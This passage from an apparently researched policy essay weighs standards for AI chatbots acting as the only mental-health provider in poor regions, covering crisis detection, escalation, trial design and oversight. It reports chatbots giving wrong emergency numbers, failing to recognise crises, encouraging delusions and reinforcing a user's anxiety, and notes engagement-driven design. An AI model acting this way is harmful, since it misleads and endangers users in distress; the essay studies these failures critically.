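| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The psychologists scored best on self-destructive thoughts, while all three models scored worse on that topic than on depression. The comparison is rough because the psychologists and the models answered different requests and another AI model scored the answers. Two of the three models are also small and cheap. Even so, there is no good reason to assume a high score in English carries over to Bangla, let alone to a language with far less text online.

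*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) used transcripts from Lebanon's national lifeline to train models to identify callers at risk. The best models were better at separating high-risk calls from the rest than at separating callers with any risk from those with none. The researchers want to test the software as an aid to the lifeline's operators, who would still talk to callers themselves.

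Chatbots also give people the wrong emergency numbers. When Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, none gave an adequate response, according to Scienceline. Of the 23 that recommended emergency care, 18 first gave phone numbers for another country. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that even after users named their country, only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the correct number. These tests date from 2025, and models have improved since. An operator can fix this fault cheaply by keeping a list of local numbers and calling each one every month.

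### How many alarms, and how many hours?

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when few users are in danger. If 10,000 people use a tool in a month and 1% of them are at acute risk of suicide, a tool with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100 people and misses ten. If its specificity is 95%, it also mistakenly flags 5% of the other 9,900 users, or 495 people. The tool therefore produces 585 alerts, of which 90 are real.

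To convert this to staff time, we assume it takes half an hour to read each flagged conversation and phone the user, and another two hours to help each person who really is in danger.

| | 90% specificity | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 1,080 | 585 | 189 |
| Real alerts | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 990 | 495 | 99 |
| People missed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hours spent checking alerts | 540 | 293 | 95 |
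| Hours spent helping people in danger | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Total hours in the month | 720 | 473 | 275 |

At 95% specificity, this is a full-time job for about three people, and fewer than one in six of the users they phone is in danger, compared with nearly half at 99%. Better specificity saves the staff a lot of time, but the tool still misses ten people in danger.

The true share of users at acute risk could be quite different from 1%. OpenAI's estimate for severe distress among ChatGPT users was much lower. About one in eight Friendship Bench participants reported suicidal thoughts, but most of them were probably not in immediate danger. If fewer users were at risk, the number of false alarms would hardly change, so a larger share of the calls would be unnecessary.

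Operators can also make a detector look more accurate by counting false alarms per conversation instead of per user. If a tool checks every conversation and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, its specificity is 99% per conversation. But a user who has ten safe conversations in a month has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent, so the tool belongs in the first column of the table, not the last.

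Lowering the threshold for an alert finds more people in danger but also flags more who are safe. In the Wysa study, looking up labelled examples helped Gemini 2.5 Pro find 86% of the messages about panic attacks, up from 56%, but the share of harmless messages it correctly did not flag fell from 90% to 75%. At that rate, our 10,000 users would generate almost 2,500 false alarms a month. Wysa sends flagged messages for further review, which is sensible if someone is available to review them.

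### What no serious events can prove

Developers often report that a trial had no serious safety events. Under the rule of three, the highest event rate still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3 divided by the number of people in the trial. If none of 1,000 users had an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The rule comes from the chance that none of *n* users has a serious event, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each user has a chance *p* of one. Setting this equal to 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result, gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. At a rate of 0.3%, a group of 1,000 users would have no serious events about one time in twenty. At the same rate, a national programme with a million users would have about 3,000.

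To rule out a rate of safety incidents above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to follow 30,000 people without a single incident, and they would have to know what had happened to those who stopped replying. Most trials of AI tools are much smaller. In the ChatMind trial, 104 people used an AI tool and Kuta reported no safety incidents, but the true rate could still be almost 3%.

The evidence is even weaker for how a tool handles crises. If 1% of users are at acute risk, a trial of 1,000 people includes only ten on whom to test the tool's response. Even if nothing goes wrong in the trial, the tool's true failure rate among users in danger could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. This figure comes from the exact calculation because the rule of three is too rough for so few people.

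When a user comes to serious harm, the tool is not necessarily the cause. Some people with depression attempt suicide whatever care they get, so a large programme will have deaths among its users even if it saves lives. To tell whether the tool caused the harm, researchers need a comparison group or good local figures on suicide, and many poor countries lack such figures.

### What lay programmes do

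Lay counselling programmes don't expect the counsellor to handle a suicidal client alone. The counsellor asks directly whether the client has thought about suicide, has a plan and means to act on it. If the danger seems immediate, the counsellor stays with the client, calls a supervisor and involves a relative the client trusts. The supervisor decides whether the client needs a clinic or hospital, and someone checks on the client in the following days. The Friendship Bench and the apprenticeship programmes both worked roughly like this.

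An AI tool can ask the same questions, and the best models may now ask them more reliably than many trained helpers. In the Swiss role plays, only one of 13 experienced helpers proposed a safety plan. But almost everything a counsellor does after asking these questions requires another person. Vowels and colleagues point out that general chatbots usually can't confirm who or where a user is, contact a local service, or find out whether help arrived. In AI trials, staff stepped in to do these things.

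### Where there is nobody to send

In many places, the usual advice to call a crisis line or an ambulance is useless. There may be no crisis line, or an ambulance may take hours, cost a month's income or never come. Calling the police may be worse than doing nothing. In 2023, WHO counted at least 23 countries where attempting suicide was a crime. In such countries, an automatic alert to the authorities could get a user arrested, and a stored conversation could become evidence against them. Alerts there should go to health workers or to people the user has chosen, and the operator should keep as little record as possible of why it sent an alert.

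Some forms of help, such as a safety plan, don't depend on an ambulance. A safety plan is a short list that a person writes while she is calm. It includes her warning signs, things that distract her, people and places that help, whom to call, and how to put anything dangerous out of reach. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients in nine emergency departments for US veterans. Some of the departments made a safety plan with each patient and phoned at least twice afterwards. Over six months, 3% of their patients attempted suicide or came close to it, compared with 5.3% at the other departments. The researchers did not assign the departments at random, and the calls may have mattered more than the plan. A chatbot can easily help someone write the list, but this study is not evidence that a plan works without human support.

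Trusted contacts are people whom the user names in advance. Cheryl King and colleagues asked suicidal American teenagers in hospital to choose adults to support them, then trained those adults and phoned them every week for three months. The programme did not clearly reduce suicide attempts in the first year. But when the researchers checked death records in 2019, more than a decade later, two of the teenagers in the programme had died, compared with 13 in a comparison group of about the same size. Because there were so few deaths, the result needs repeating. The adults also had training and weekly support, so an app that only messages a contact is a different and much weaker treatment.

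A contact can also be dangerous. A woman may sign up and name the husband who beats her, and a family may punish a daughter for the shame of a suicide attempt. The tool should ask the user who is safe to call, about what, and when. It should let her change her answers and never contact a relative about violence or abuse without her agreement. If the user is a child and the danger is at home, the contact has to be someone outside the home.

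A regional call-back team would be a small group of trained people who phone users after an alert and keep phoning until the users are safe. The best evidence for repeated contact comes from a WHO trial that Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues published in 2008. It followed 1,867 people in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China who had come to emergency departments after attempting suicide. Half got an hour-long conversation before they left and nine calls or visits over 18 months. In that group, 0.2% died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who got ordinary care.

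That is a striking result from countries with limited services, and most health systems could manage repeated calls. But every patient in the trial had already reached a hospital and met a clinician in person. Nobody seems to have tested whether a call works when the caller is a stranger responding to a chatbot's alert. Some users would welcome the call, while others might feel spied on and stop telling the chatbot the truth. Before the first conversation, the tool should therefore explain when a person might read the user's messages or call them.

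### An escalation standard

An AI tool that is the only provider needs a crisis plan that an outsider can test. Vowels and colleagues say anyone using AI models in care should decide who responds, when a clinician takes over responsibility, and what follow-up the user gets. In a low-resource setting, these recommendations could become four requirements.

| Requirement | What it means | How to test it |
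| --- | --- | --- |
| A named recipient | A trained person or team has agreed to take this tool's alerts and speaks the users' languages | Call the duty phone at random times, including at night |
| A response time | A person speaks to the user within, for example, 30 minutes if the danger is immediate and a day if it is not | Compare the time of each alert with the time of the first real conversation |
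| A tested hand-over | The whole chain works, from the user's message to the call | Have testers pose as users in danger, in every language the tool offers |
| A record of outcomes | For each alert, the operator knows whether anyone reached the user and whether she was safe a week later | Contact a sample of users and compare their accounts with the record |

The hand-over test should cover all six dangers, not just suicide, and include hints as well as explicit statements. The operator can use the rule of three to decide how many tests to run. If 60 in a row succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 5%. If the operator runs only ten and all succeed, the chain could still fail about a quarter of the time.

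The times in the table are suggestions, and a programme that can manage an hour but not 30 minutes should say so and keep to it. Displaying a phone number does not meet the standard, even if the number is correct, because a person in crisis may not call it and nobody would know. A trained lay counsellor on the phone is enough for the first response, without a psychiatrist or an ambulance, as long as she has a supervisor and a list of the care available nearby.

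The operator should also track outcomes for users in danger whom the tool missed. These users won't appear in the tool's alerts, so the operator has to look for them by phoning a random sample of unflagged users and some of those who stopped replying.

### Would this deny help to the places with the least care?

This standard will be hardest to meet in the places with the fewest services. If a tool helps 10 in every 100 users to recover, as in the hypothetical district, refusing it to 10,000 people means about 1,000 fewer recoveries. Refusing it doesn't protect the 100 people at acute risk either, because they already had no care. On this view, the standard would make doing nothing look like a ministry's safest choice, even though it would harm citizens the most.

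This argument is strong against requiring a nearby hospital, but weaker against requiring a phone call. A user who can reach an online chatbot can usually receive a call, and the caller can work in another city. The usual obstacles to arranging such calls are money, language and organisation.

Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about 730 hours a month, which is more than the 473 hours of work in the example with 95% specificity. At an assumed $5 an hour, this costs about $3,650 a month, or 37 cents for each of the 10,000 users. Supervision, phones and a second person for busy nights would add to this. That is a large increase for a tool that costs about a dollar per user per month, but it is still cheap compared with most kinds of care. A programme with only 1,000 users would pay almost the same for night cover, so small programmes should share a regional team.

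A tool that fails may also make things worse for people at risk than having no tool. A woman who finally tells someone that she wants to die, and gets a number that nobody answers, may be less willing to tell anyone again. She may also have turned to the tool instead of a neighbour who would have come round. Nobody has measured how often either happens, so these possibilities justify caution but don't prove harm.

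Language is a harder problem. For a small language, an operator may not find enough trained speakers to answer alerts at night, and the model is also likely to perform worst. The standard could then delay a tool that would have helped people. The operator can limit this loss by starting small. Two trained speakers sharing a duty phone might cover a few hundred users in one district, and the programme can admit more people as it trains more staff.

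## How effective must the tool be, and compared with what?

A crisis plan protects the few users who are in danger at any given time. The tool also has to help the others enough to be worth offering, and how much is enough depends on what they would have without it. Defenders of AI-only care usually say that a chatbot is better than nothing. Written out in full, their argument has three premises:

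1. Without the tool, the person would get no care.
2. The tool does the person more good than harm.
3. Offering the tool does not delay or replace better care.

If all three are true, offering the tool is better than withholding it.

### Is the alternative really nothing?

In low-resource settings, the alternative to an AI tool is often no professional care. Herkewitz, in *Is chatbot therapy better than nothing where care is scarce?*, reports that Nigeria has 262 psychiatrists for 240 million people, or about one for every 900,000. In Kusterbeck's *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots* (2025), the clinical ethicist Amitabha Palmer says the question to ask about these chatbots is "Compared to what?", because many people are choosing between a chatbot and no help at all.

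People without a therapist may still have someone to talk to. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't use chatbots for personal advice, found that the choice depended heavily on their money, information and social ties. One participant would not use AI for mental health because friends and family could help more. Others had plenty of people around them but used a chatbot for questions they thought those people would not understand. So the alternative to the tool can differ between neighbours, and even between one person's problems, as when a widow might talk to her sister about grief but tell nobody about her debts.

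Many people also recover without treatment, so a tool's benefit is only the improvement beyond what would have happened without it. *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people in low-income countries do not see a need for care even when they have symptoms. So fewer people would use a chatbot than the treatment gap suggests, and trials that recruit volunteers provide little evidence about people who would not volunteer.

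### Does the tool do more good than harm?

It probably does, on average, for people like those in the trials, such as the Mexican women who used Mindsurf. But *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (2025) points out that most chatbot studies cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often exclude people with severe, multiple or high-risk conditions. We can only guess whether the second premise holds for those people.

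*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) found that therapy chatbots encouraged delusions and failed to recognise crises. Newer models make these mistakes less often. The paper also evaluates chatbots as replacements for therapists, but our farmer has no therapist. A chatbot that fails that test could therefore still leave her better off than she is now.

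An average benefit can hide harm to some users. Suppose that 13 of every 100 users recover because of a tool and 3 others become depressed because of it. A trial that counted only how many people were depressed at the end would show ten fewer depressed people per 100. In a clinic, someone might notice that the three were getting worse and change their treatment, but when the tool is the only provider, there is no one to do this.

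In *Unequal benefits, unequal harms*, the British patient advocate David Gilbert describes asking ChatGPT about withdrawal symptoms after he cut down an anti-anxiety medicine. The answers helped, but within weeks he was asking about links between his anxiety and his eye movements, and the replies reinforced his worry. He showed the conversation to his therapist, who told him to stop. He later went back to using ChatGPT, more cautiously. This is one man's story, but his therapist broke the pattern, and a person with only a chatbot would have had to notice it alone.

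### Does it delay better care?

The trials have produced conflicting results on whether a chatbot makes users more or less likely to seek therapy. Where there are no therapists, a chatbot can't delay anyone's appointment, but it can lead the district to put off hiring a counsellor. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* warns that AI tools could displace in-person services in rural or low-resource settings. Even if the third premise is true now, it may therefore no longer hold in five years, so a ministry that relies on it should recheck it on fixed dates.

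Even if all three premises hold, they show only that a chatbot is better than nothing. A leaflet or recorded breathing exercises might be too. To justify choosing a chatbot, its supporters need a fourth premise, that nothing else the same money could buy would help more. Comparing the chatbot with nothing can't settle whether that premise is true.

### Waiting has victims too

The best case for AI-only care is that people are depressed now, and training and supervising enough counsellors to treat them will take many years. If 3,000 people in a district would use a tool each year and it helped 10 in every 100 recover, each year of waiting for better evidence would mean about 300 fewer recoveries. A death after a conversation with a chatbot makes the news, but hardly anyone counts the people harmed by the delay, because they never became patients.

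Some ethicists accept much of this case. Burley, Hughes and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Ethics of Automating Therapy* that regulators should welcome AI in mental health care, partly because it can reach places with too few providers. Alison Darcy of Woebot Health, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, worries that people hold AI to "different, higher standards than any other health intervention". She has a commercial interest in saying so, but she has a point. Lay counselling programmes expanded based on evidence that reviewers rate as low to moderate, so it would be unfair to demand near-certainty only from chatbots.

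This is a strong argument against waiting for perfect evidence, but it doesn't justify skipping the trial. A ministry can rarely launch a tool in every village at once, so it can draw lots to decide which villages go first and compare them with those still waiting. If the launch would have taken a year anyway, the trial doesn't delay anyone's access.

### Could a chatbot be worse than no therapist?

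The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, takes a milder view than the headline of his GBH interview, *Why a chatbot therapist could be worse than no therapist at all* (2024). He thinks a chatbot is probably better than nothing in the short term, and calls the insistence on human therapy or nothing "elitist". But he worries about the habits people form over time. A chatbot is always available, always sounds sympathetic and never needs anything back, and someone who gets used to that may lose patience with the friction and disappointment of real relationships. Palmer raises the related concern that a technology can benefit each user while displacing activities that sustain a society's values.

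Companies may make this worse. Briana Vecchione, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, told Herkewitz that developers typically optimise these systems for engagement and that users often say they are unsure when to stop.

The best reply is that treatment can be time-limited. The Mexican women used Mindsurf for about four hours over six months, contrary to Eisikovits's claim that "none of these interactions are short term", and they felt less lonely than the women without it. That result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that chatbots spoil people for human company, but it doesn't show that companion apps are harmless when people use them every night for years. Eisikovits also co-wrote the more favourable paper by Burley and colleagues, which treats the value of one-sided relationships with chatbots as a question for research. A tool meant to be the only provider should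 therefore offer a time-limited course, and its trial should measure loneliness and time spent with other people.

### Two-tier care

Another objection is that poor people will get chatbots while rich people keep their therapists. An American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication cites a systematic review that raises this risk. In the same publication, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman calls it "extraordinarily naive" to assume that any policy can stop AI from worsening inequalities in health care. He thinks AI should supplement human carers and never replace them.

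But care already has two tiers, and the farmer has access to neither. Keeping a chatbot from her doesn't narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Cheaper care also isn't necessarily worse. SUMMIT found that lay counsellors, whose care might have seemed second-class too, did as well as specialists with one treatment. Darcy reports that the Woebot users whose depression and stress improved most were more likely to be young, uninsured Black men. This comes from a company's analysis of its own users and can't show that Woebot caused the improvement, but it is a reason not to assume that disadvantaged people benefit least.

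The reply fails when AI replaces care that people already have. If a ministry replaces village counselling posts with an AI tool but keeps the posts in the capital, it has created the second tier itself. The objection is also stronger within a country than between countries, because one government decides what both groups get.

### Who gets to decide?

*Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* (Pozzi and De Proost, 2024) discusses Karim, an Arabic chatbot that the company X2AI launched in 2016 for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The company tried it with only 60 Syrians, mostly men and boys, in a country with more than a million Syrian refugees. Karim was a version of Tess, which supplemented human therapy in the United States, but the refugees used Karim without professional supervision. The company presented it to them as a "friend".

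Pozzi and De Proost call the resulting harm participatory injustice, a term from the philosopher Christopher Hookway. It means unfairly excluding people from a shared inquiry, for example by letting them answer questions but not ask whether those are the right questions. Therapy is partly such an inquiry, since patient and therapist work out together what is wrong. If a chatbot has only Western categories for distress, a refugee may be unable to make herself understood. They think distributing scarce care more fairly does not excuse this second injustice.

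Part of the objection doesn't apply to generative chatbots, because users can describe their troubles in their own words and correct the chatbot. Karim's makers also hired Syrians to correct how it handled the local dialect. People are also excluded when they have no care at all. If refugees who understood the drawbacks still wanted the tool, it would be odd to deny it to them to protect their right to take part.

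That reply works only if somebody asks the people who would use the tool. Gilbert argues for designing and running these tools together with people who have been mentally ill. In a district programme, a panel of likely users could help decide which problems the tool covers, which outcomes the trial measures and how much benefit they would give up for convenience. The panel should also be able to reject the tool, so it needs to meet before the ministry signs the contract, after which it would have little influence.

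### Care without a carer

The deepest objection is that a chatbot imitates a relationship it can't have. In *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, Kreitmair (2025) argues that a good clinical encounter requires recognition, in which two people treat each other as people whose reasons matter. Recognition has to be free, conscious and mutual, and she thinks chatbots meet none of these conditions. Her example is Linda, an AI "nurse" that asks a heart patient about his grandchildren and his dog while on-screen captions label the questions as empathy. Kreitmair argues that Linda expresses no empathy.

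Some patients prefer a chatbot because it can't judge them. Kreitmair answers that acceptance is meaningful only from someone who could have disapproved. That may be true, but a person too ashamed to see a counsellor gets neither acceptance nor treatment. Herbener and colleagues cite a review that ranks stigma fourth among ten barriers to seeking care.

Kreitmair also considers the objection that human clinicians are scarce. She says staff shortages don't oblige health systems to provide inadequate encounters, because there may be other solutions. This is a reasonable answer to an American hospital that wants to save on nurses, but a weak one to a district with five specialised workers for 500,000 people.

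A better reply is that a tool can be useful without pretending to be a person. Self-help books don't recognise their readers either, and few people call them unethical. Kreitmair herself accepts chatbots that give information without imitating a person, although only as a supplement to clinicians. A tool could teach the same exercises without a human name, a face or claims to have been worrying about the user. Some people might then use it less, and a trial could measure how many.

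Even without the pretence, a chatbot can't have a carer's duties. *The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots* describes an "ethical gap" between the relationships that chatbots simulate and the obligations that go with them. In an example from *Regulating AI in Mental Health*, a user's support chatbot told her on WhatsApp that its free version was ending and only paying customers could continue. A therapist who dropped a patient this way would be breaking professional rules. The organisation that runs a chatbot can have duties, and it could at least promise that nobody will lose access in the middle of a course of treatment.

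### The dispute over HIV trials

Choosing a comparison is a moral decision as well as a scientific one, as medical researchers learned in the 1990s. By 1994, the ACTG 076 trial had shown that the drug AZT could stop many pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. The full course covered pregnancy, delivery and the baby's first six weeks, and cost $800 to $1,000. Few of the worst-affected countries could afford this, so researchers looked for a shorter course. *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism* (Saha, 1998) reports that 15 of the 16 new studies compared the shorter course with a placebo.

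In 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe argued that the researchers running these trials were withholding an effective treatment from women whose babies would become infected as a result. Lurie also thought the researchers should have tested whether a short course kept most of the benefit of the long one, which they couldn't learn by comparing the short course with no treatment.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the two US agencies that funded many of the trials, defended the trials in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*. They said that a placebo group gives definitive answers about whether a treatment is safe and effective in the place where doctors will use it. Other defenders added that the women in the placebo groups lost nothing, because they would have had no AZT anyway. Lurie agreed but thought that relying on this fact took advantage of the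 women's poverty. He warned that if local neglect sets the standard, researchers could use the same excuse with neglected patients in rich countries. His warning applies to chatbots too, since more than half of US counties have no psychiatric services.

In February 1998, the first result from the placebo trial showed that a $50 course of AZT reduced mother-to-child transmission of HIV by 40 to 50%, according to The New York Review of Books. The long course reduced it more, but countries such as Thailand could afford the $50 course. The result was useful, but some babies in the placebo group had caught HIV infections that the long course would probably have prevented.

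Landes (2005) argues in *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research in developing countries?* that local care is not a neutral starting point, because foreign debt and the conditions attached to international loans had weakened health services in poor countries. Researchers from rich countries therefore can't treat the lack of care as simply a local fact. *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* makes a related distinction between the care people get and the care the region's public health experts agree they should get.

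International guidelines have disagreed for decades about what new treatments should be compared with. In 2000, the World Medical Association changed its Declaration of Helsinki to say that researchers should test new treatments against the best current ones. According to *Microbicides Development Programme*, guidance from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, UNAIDS and others contradicted it. Nuffield said the comparison group should get at least the best treatment available in the national public health system.

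The same argument arose again in 2026 over a trial with 14,000 newborns in Guinea-Bissau. Half would have received a hepatitis B vaccine at birth and half at six weeks, the age set by national policy. CIDRAP News' *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical* reports WHO's response that "exploiting scarcity is not ethical". The researchers replied that no child would get fewer vaccines than under national policy. The government stopped the trial, according to CIDRAP News' *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*.

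Lay counselling, like the long AZT course, is an effective treatment that most people can't get. Giving the comparison group nothing in a trial of an AI tool therefore raises a milder form of the same problem. HIV infection is permanent, whereas depression often lifts, though some people will lose a job or attempt suicide while they wait. Lay counselling is also less reliable than AZT, as the AFFIRM trial showed.

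An untreated comparison group therefore seems acceptable if the district has no counselling and no realistic prospect of it, the wait is short, everyone has an emergency contact, and participants get the tool or counselling afterwards. But researchers shouldn't be too quick to call counselling unaffordable. At the Friendship Bench's price of $16.50 per client, offering it to 250 people would cost about $4,000. Starting a programme from scratch would cost more, but almost everything else in a large trial also costs more than $4,000.

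### Matching the comparison to the situation

| Situation | Fair comparison | What the tool has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No counselling exists, and nobody can fund it in the next few years | Enhanced usual care or no care | A clear benefit |
| A lay counselling programme exists, or the ministry or a donor could afford one | Lay counselling | That it loses no more of the benefit than a limit set in advance |
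| The tool would replace specialists whom people can actually see | Those specialists | The same, with a stricter limit |

The third situation will be rare in low-resource settings. Demanding that a chatbot match a psychiatrist whom nobody can see would protect no one.

It is harder to say when counselling is affordable. If the money for the tool could instead pay for a working counselling programme, even a small one, the ministry has a choice and needs a trial that compares the two. Counselling doesn't have to be affordable for everyone, because the tool isn't either. At 4 cents per person, the median for low-income countries, a district of 500,000 has about $20,000 a year for mental health. Spent on a single programme, that would pay for about 1,200 Friendship Bench clients or 3,300 Mindsurf users, out of 15,000 people with depression.

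### A non-inferiority example

Suppose earlier trials show that lay counselling improves depression by 0.5 SD more than usual care, and the ministry wants an AI tool to preserve at least half of that benefit. The tool can then be at most 0.25 SD worse than counselling. This non-inferiority margin equals 1.25 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5 points.

Requiring the tool to preserve half of the benefit is a value judgement, but price gives some support for it. Mindsurf costs a little over a third as much per person as the Friendship Bench, so if it preserved half of the benefit, the same money would do more good in total. A person who would otherwise have seen a counsellor would still benefit less, so likely users should have a say in how much loss of benefit is acceptable.

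Suppose the trial finds a difference of −0.10 SD, meaning the tool did slightly worse. The conclusion depends on the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Difference | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.02 | Non-inferior, because the whole interval is above −0.25 |
| −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.10 | Inconclusive, because the tool could be worse than the margin allows |

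Even with the first result, the tool could be less effective than counselling. If counselling gains 0.5 SD, the tool might gain only 0.28. The second trial had the same estimate but was too small to show whether the tool is acceptable. Its interval corresponds to about 190 people per group, while an interval as narrow as the first takes about 530.

To plan a trial, researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority if the tool really is as good as counselling. The number of people needed in each group is

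*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 250

Here 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the margin. The calculation assumes that the true difference is zero. If the tool is really 0.10 SD worse, only 0.15 SD separates the true difference from the margin, and each group needs about 700 people. A smaller margin also requires more people. With the more cautious estimate of 0.32 SD for lay counselling, a margin of half the benefit is 0.16 SD, and each group needs about 610 people even if the treatments are equally good. Allowing for dropout would raise these numbers, as would assigning whole villages instead of individuals.

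In a non-inferiority trial, unlike an ordinary trial, a useless chatbot can succeed if the counselling it is compared with hardly works, because counsellors are badly trained or few clients turn up. In Kai's trial, comparison with a waiting list revealed this problem in the therapy groups. A third group receiving enhanced usual care would reveal it here, where such a group is ethically acceptable. Otherwise, researchers should at least check that the counsellors perform as well as those in the trials used to set the margin.

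Standards can also fall from one trial to the next if each new tool is compared only with the previous one. If a chatbot preserves half of lay counselling's 0.5 SD benefit, and a cheaper chatbot later preserves half of the first chatbot's benefit, the second provides only 0.125 SD. Trials should therefore compare every new tool with lay counselling.

### An effectiveness standard

An AI tool that is the only provider should have passed a randomised trial that meets seven requirements.

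| Requirement | What the trial has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Size of benefit | At least 0.2 SD less depression than with usual care, with an interval that excludes zero; or, where counselling is affordable, non-inferiority to it |
| Language | Results in the languages its users speak, and in speech if many of them can't read easily |
| Population | Participants similar to future users in age, sex, schooling and access to phones |
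| Severity | Separate results for mild, moderate and severe symptoms |
| Functioning | Improvement in work, study or looking after a family, as well as in symptoms |
| Follow-up | Results after at least six months from at least 80% of participants, including those who stopped using the tool |
| Getting worse | No larger share of people who clearly get worse than in the comparison group |

The thresholds are judgements. A benefit of 0.2 SD is about one point on the PHQ-9, and if the benefit were much smaller, a ministry could probably find a better use for its staff's time. Six months is how long the best trial of an AI tool lasted, so requiring two years would rule out every tool now available.

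The requirements for language and population matter because developers mostly build for people outside low-resource settings. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026) notes that these chatbots were trained mainly on European and American text and suit city users with stable internet connections. Tools that need the internet or a smartphone may exclude much of the population. A trial that recruits through Instagram won't include those people, so its average result can't be applied to them.

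The operator should promise benefits only for the levels of severity at which the tool was tested. If a trial included only people with mild and moderate depression, the operator should say so and shouldn't advertise the tool for severe depression. It doesn't have to exclude everyone with a high score, since they may have nowhere else to go, but it should tell them that the evidence doesn't cover them.

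Darcy argues that evaluations should rest on the "ultimate truth of symptom improvement". Symptoms matter, but if a farmer's symptom score falls from 14 to 9 and she still can't get to her fields, she has not recovered in the way she probably cares about most. The Mexican trial set a good example by counting missed days of work.

A trial needs to define "getting worse" before it starts, for example as a rise of five points or more on the PHQ-9 depression scale, which clinicians commonly regard as a meaningful change. It also needs many participants to detect a difference in how many people get worse. If 5% of the comparison group get worse, a trial with 250 people per group can measure the difference only to within about four percentage points, so it could miss a rise to 8%. With 1,000 per group, the margin is about two points. A trial large enough to show a benefit may be too small to show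 that few people are harmed, so the operator should keep measuring harm after launch.

Mindsurf comes closest to meeting this standard. It meets most of the requirements when used in Spanish by women like those in the Mexican trial and compared with no care, though a fall in severe depression doesn't show how many women got worse. The trial provides little evidence about men, people who can't read well or speakers of other languages. Nobody has compared a generative tool with lay counselling, so no such tool yet meets the standard where counselling is affordable.

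Repeating a full trial for every language and every new model would take so long that the results would be out of date. A sensible compromise is one full trial of the tool, followed by smaller randomised tests. When the maker changes the model, the operator can give half of new users the old version and compare the two groups after eight weeks. For a new language, the operator can draw lots to decide which villages get the tool first.

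## Who should oversee the tool, and what does the law require?

A trial tests one version of a tool, with one group of people, for a few months, but after launch the model changes and new kinds of users sign up. Lay counsellors have supervisors who can notice when their work gets worse, whereas nobody sits in on a chatbot's sessions. Someone therefore has to check the chatbot's performance by reading samples of conversations, tracking users' symptoms and reviewing reports of problems.

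### An organisation that answers for the tool

Often one company makes the language model, another builds the app, and a charity or ministry offers it to the public. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) points out that this makes it hard to establish who is responsible for harmful advice and can leave users to bear the risk. *Regulating AI in Mental Health* proposes giving developers a duty of care towards users, similar to a therapist's, for as long as people use the tool.

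One organisation with a legal presence in the country should operate the tool, because a user in a rural district can hardly sue a company on another continent. The operator could be a hospital, a charity or a unit of the health ministry, and it should have a budget for oversight and the power to switch the tool off. The auditor should be independent of both the ministry and the company, since a ministry that has paid for a tool has reason to play down its failures.

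### How many conversations can a small team read?

Suppose 10,000 users have 40,000 conversations a month. If two part-time reviewers each work 100 hours a month and take ten minutes to read and score a conversation, they can review 1,200 conversations, or 3%. The reviewers could be trained lay counsellors, with a psychologist to settle doubtful cases.

If a share *p* of conversations contains a serious error and the team reads *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for three error rates.

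| Conversations read | Staff hours | 1 error in 100 (400 a month) | 1 error in 1,000 (40 a month) | 1 error in 10,000 (4 a month) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 17 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 50 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,200 | 200 | Almost 100% | 70% | 11% |

Reading a random sample of conversations finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If the team finds no serious errors in 1,200 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.25% for the true rate, which could still mean 100 conversations with serious errors a month. If reviewers miss one in five errors, the limit rises to about 0.31%.

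How much the team learns depends on the number of conversations it reads, and hardly at all on their share of the total. It learns as much from 1,200 conversations whether the programme has 10,000 users or a million. At $5 an hour, the reading costs $1,000 a month, which is 10 cents per user in a programme with 10,000 users and $1 per user in one with 1,000.

A random sample also reveals little about small groups. If 5% of conversations are in a minority language, a sample of 1,200 will include only about 60 of them, and even if all 60 are fine, the error rate in that language could still be 5%. Reviewers therefore also need a deliberately chosen sample that includes conversations flagged by software, the less common languages, very long exchanges and the last messages of people who stopped replying. They should report the two samples separately, because combining them would make errors look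 more common than they are.

Software could score every conversation, but the Kenyan tool's ratings of counselling sessions were a poor match for supervisors' judgments of which sessions were better. For now, it seems safer to use software to suggest conversations for people to read, and to keep checking how many bad ones it misses.

### Outcomes, incidents and updates

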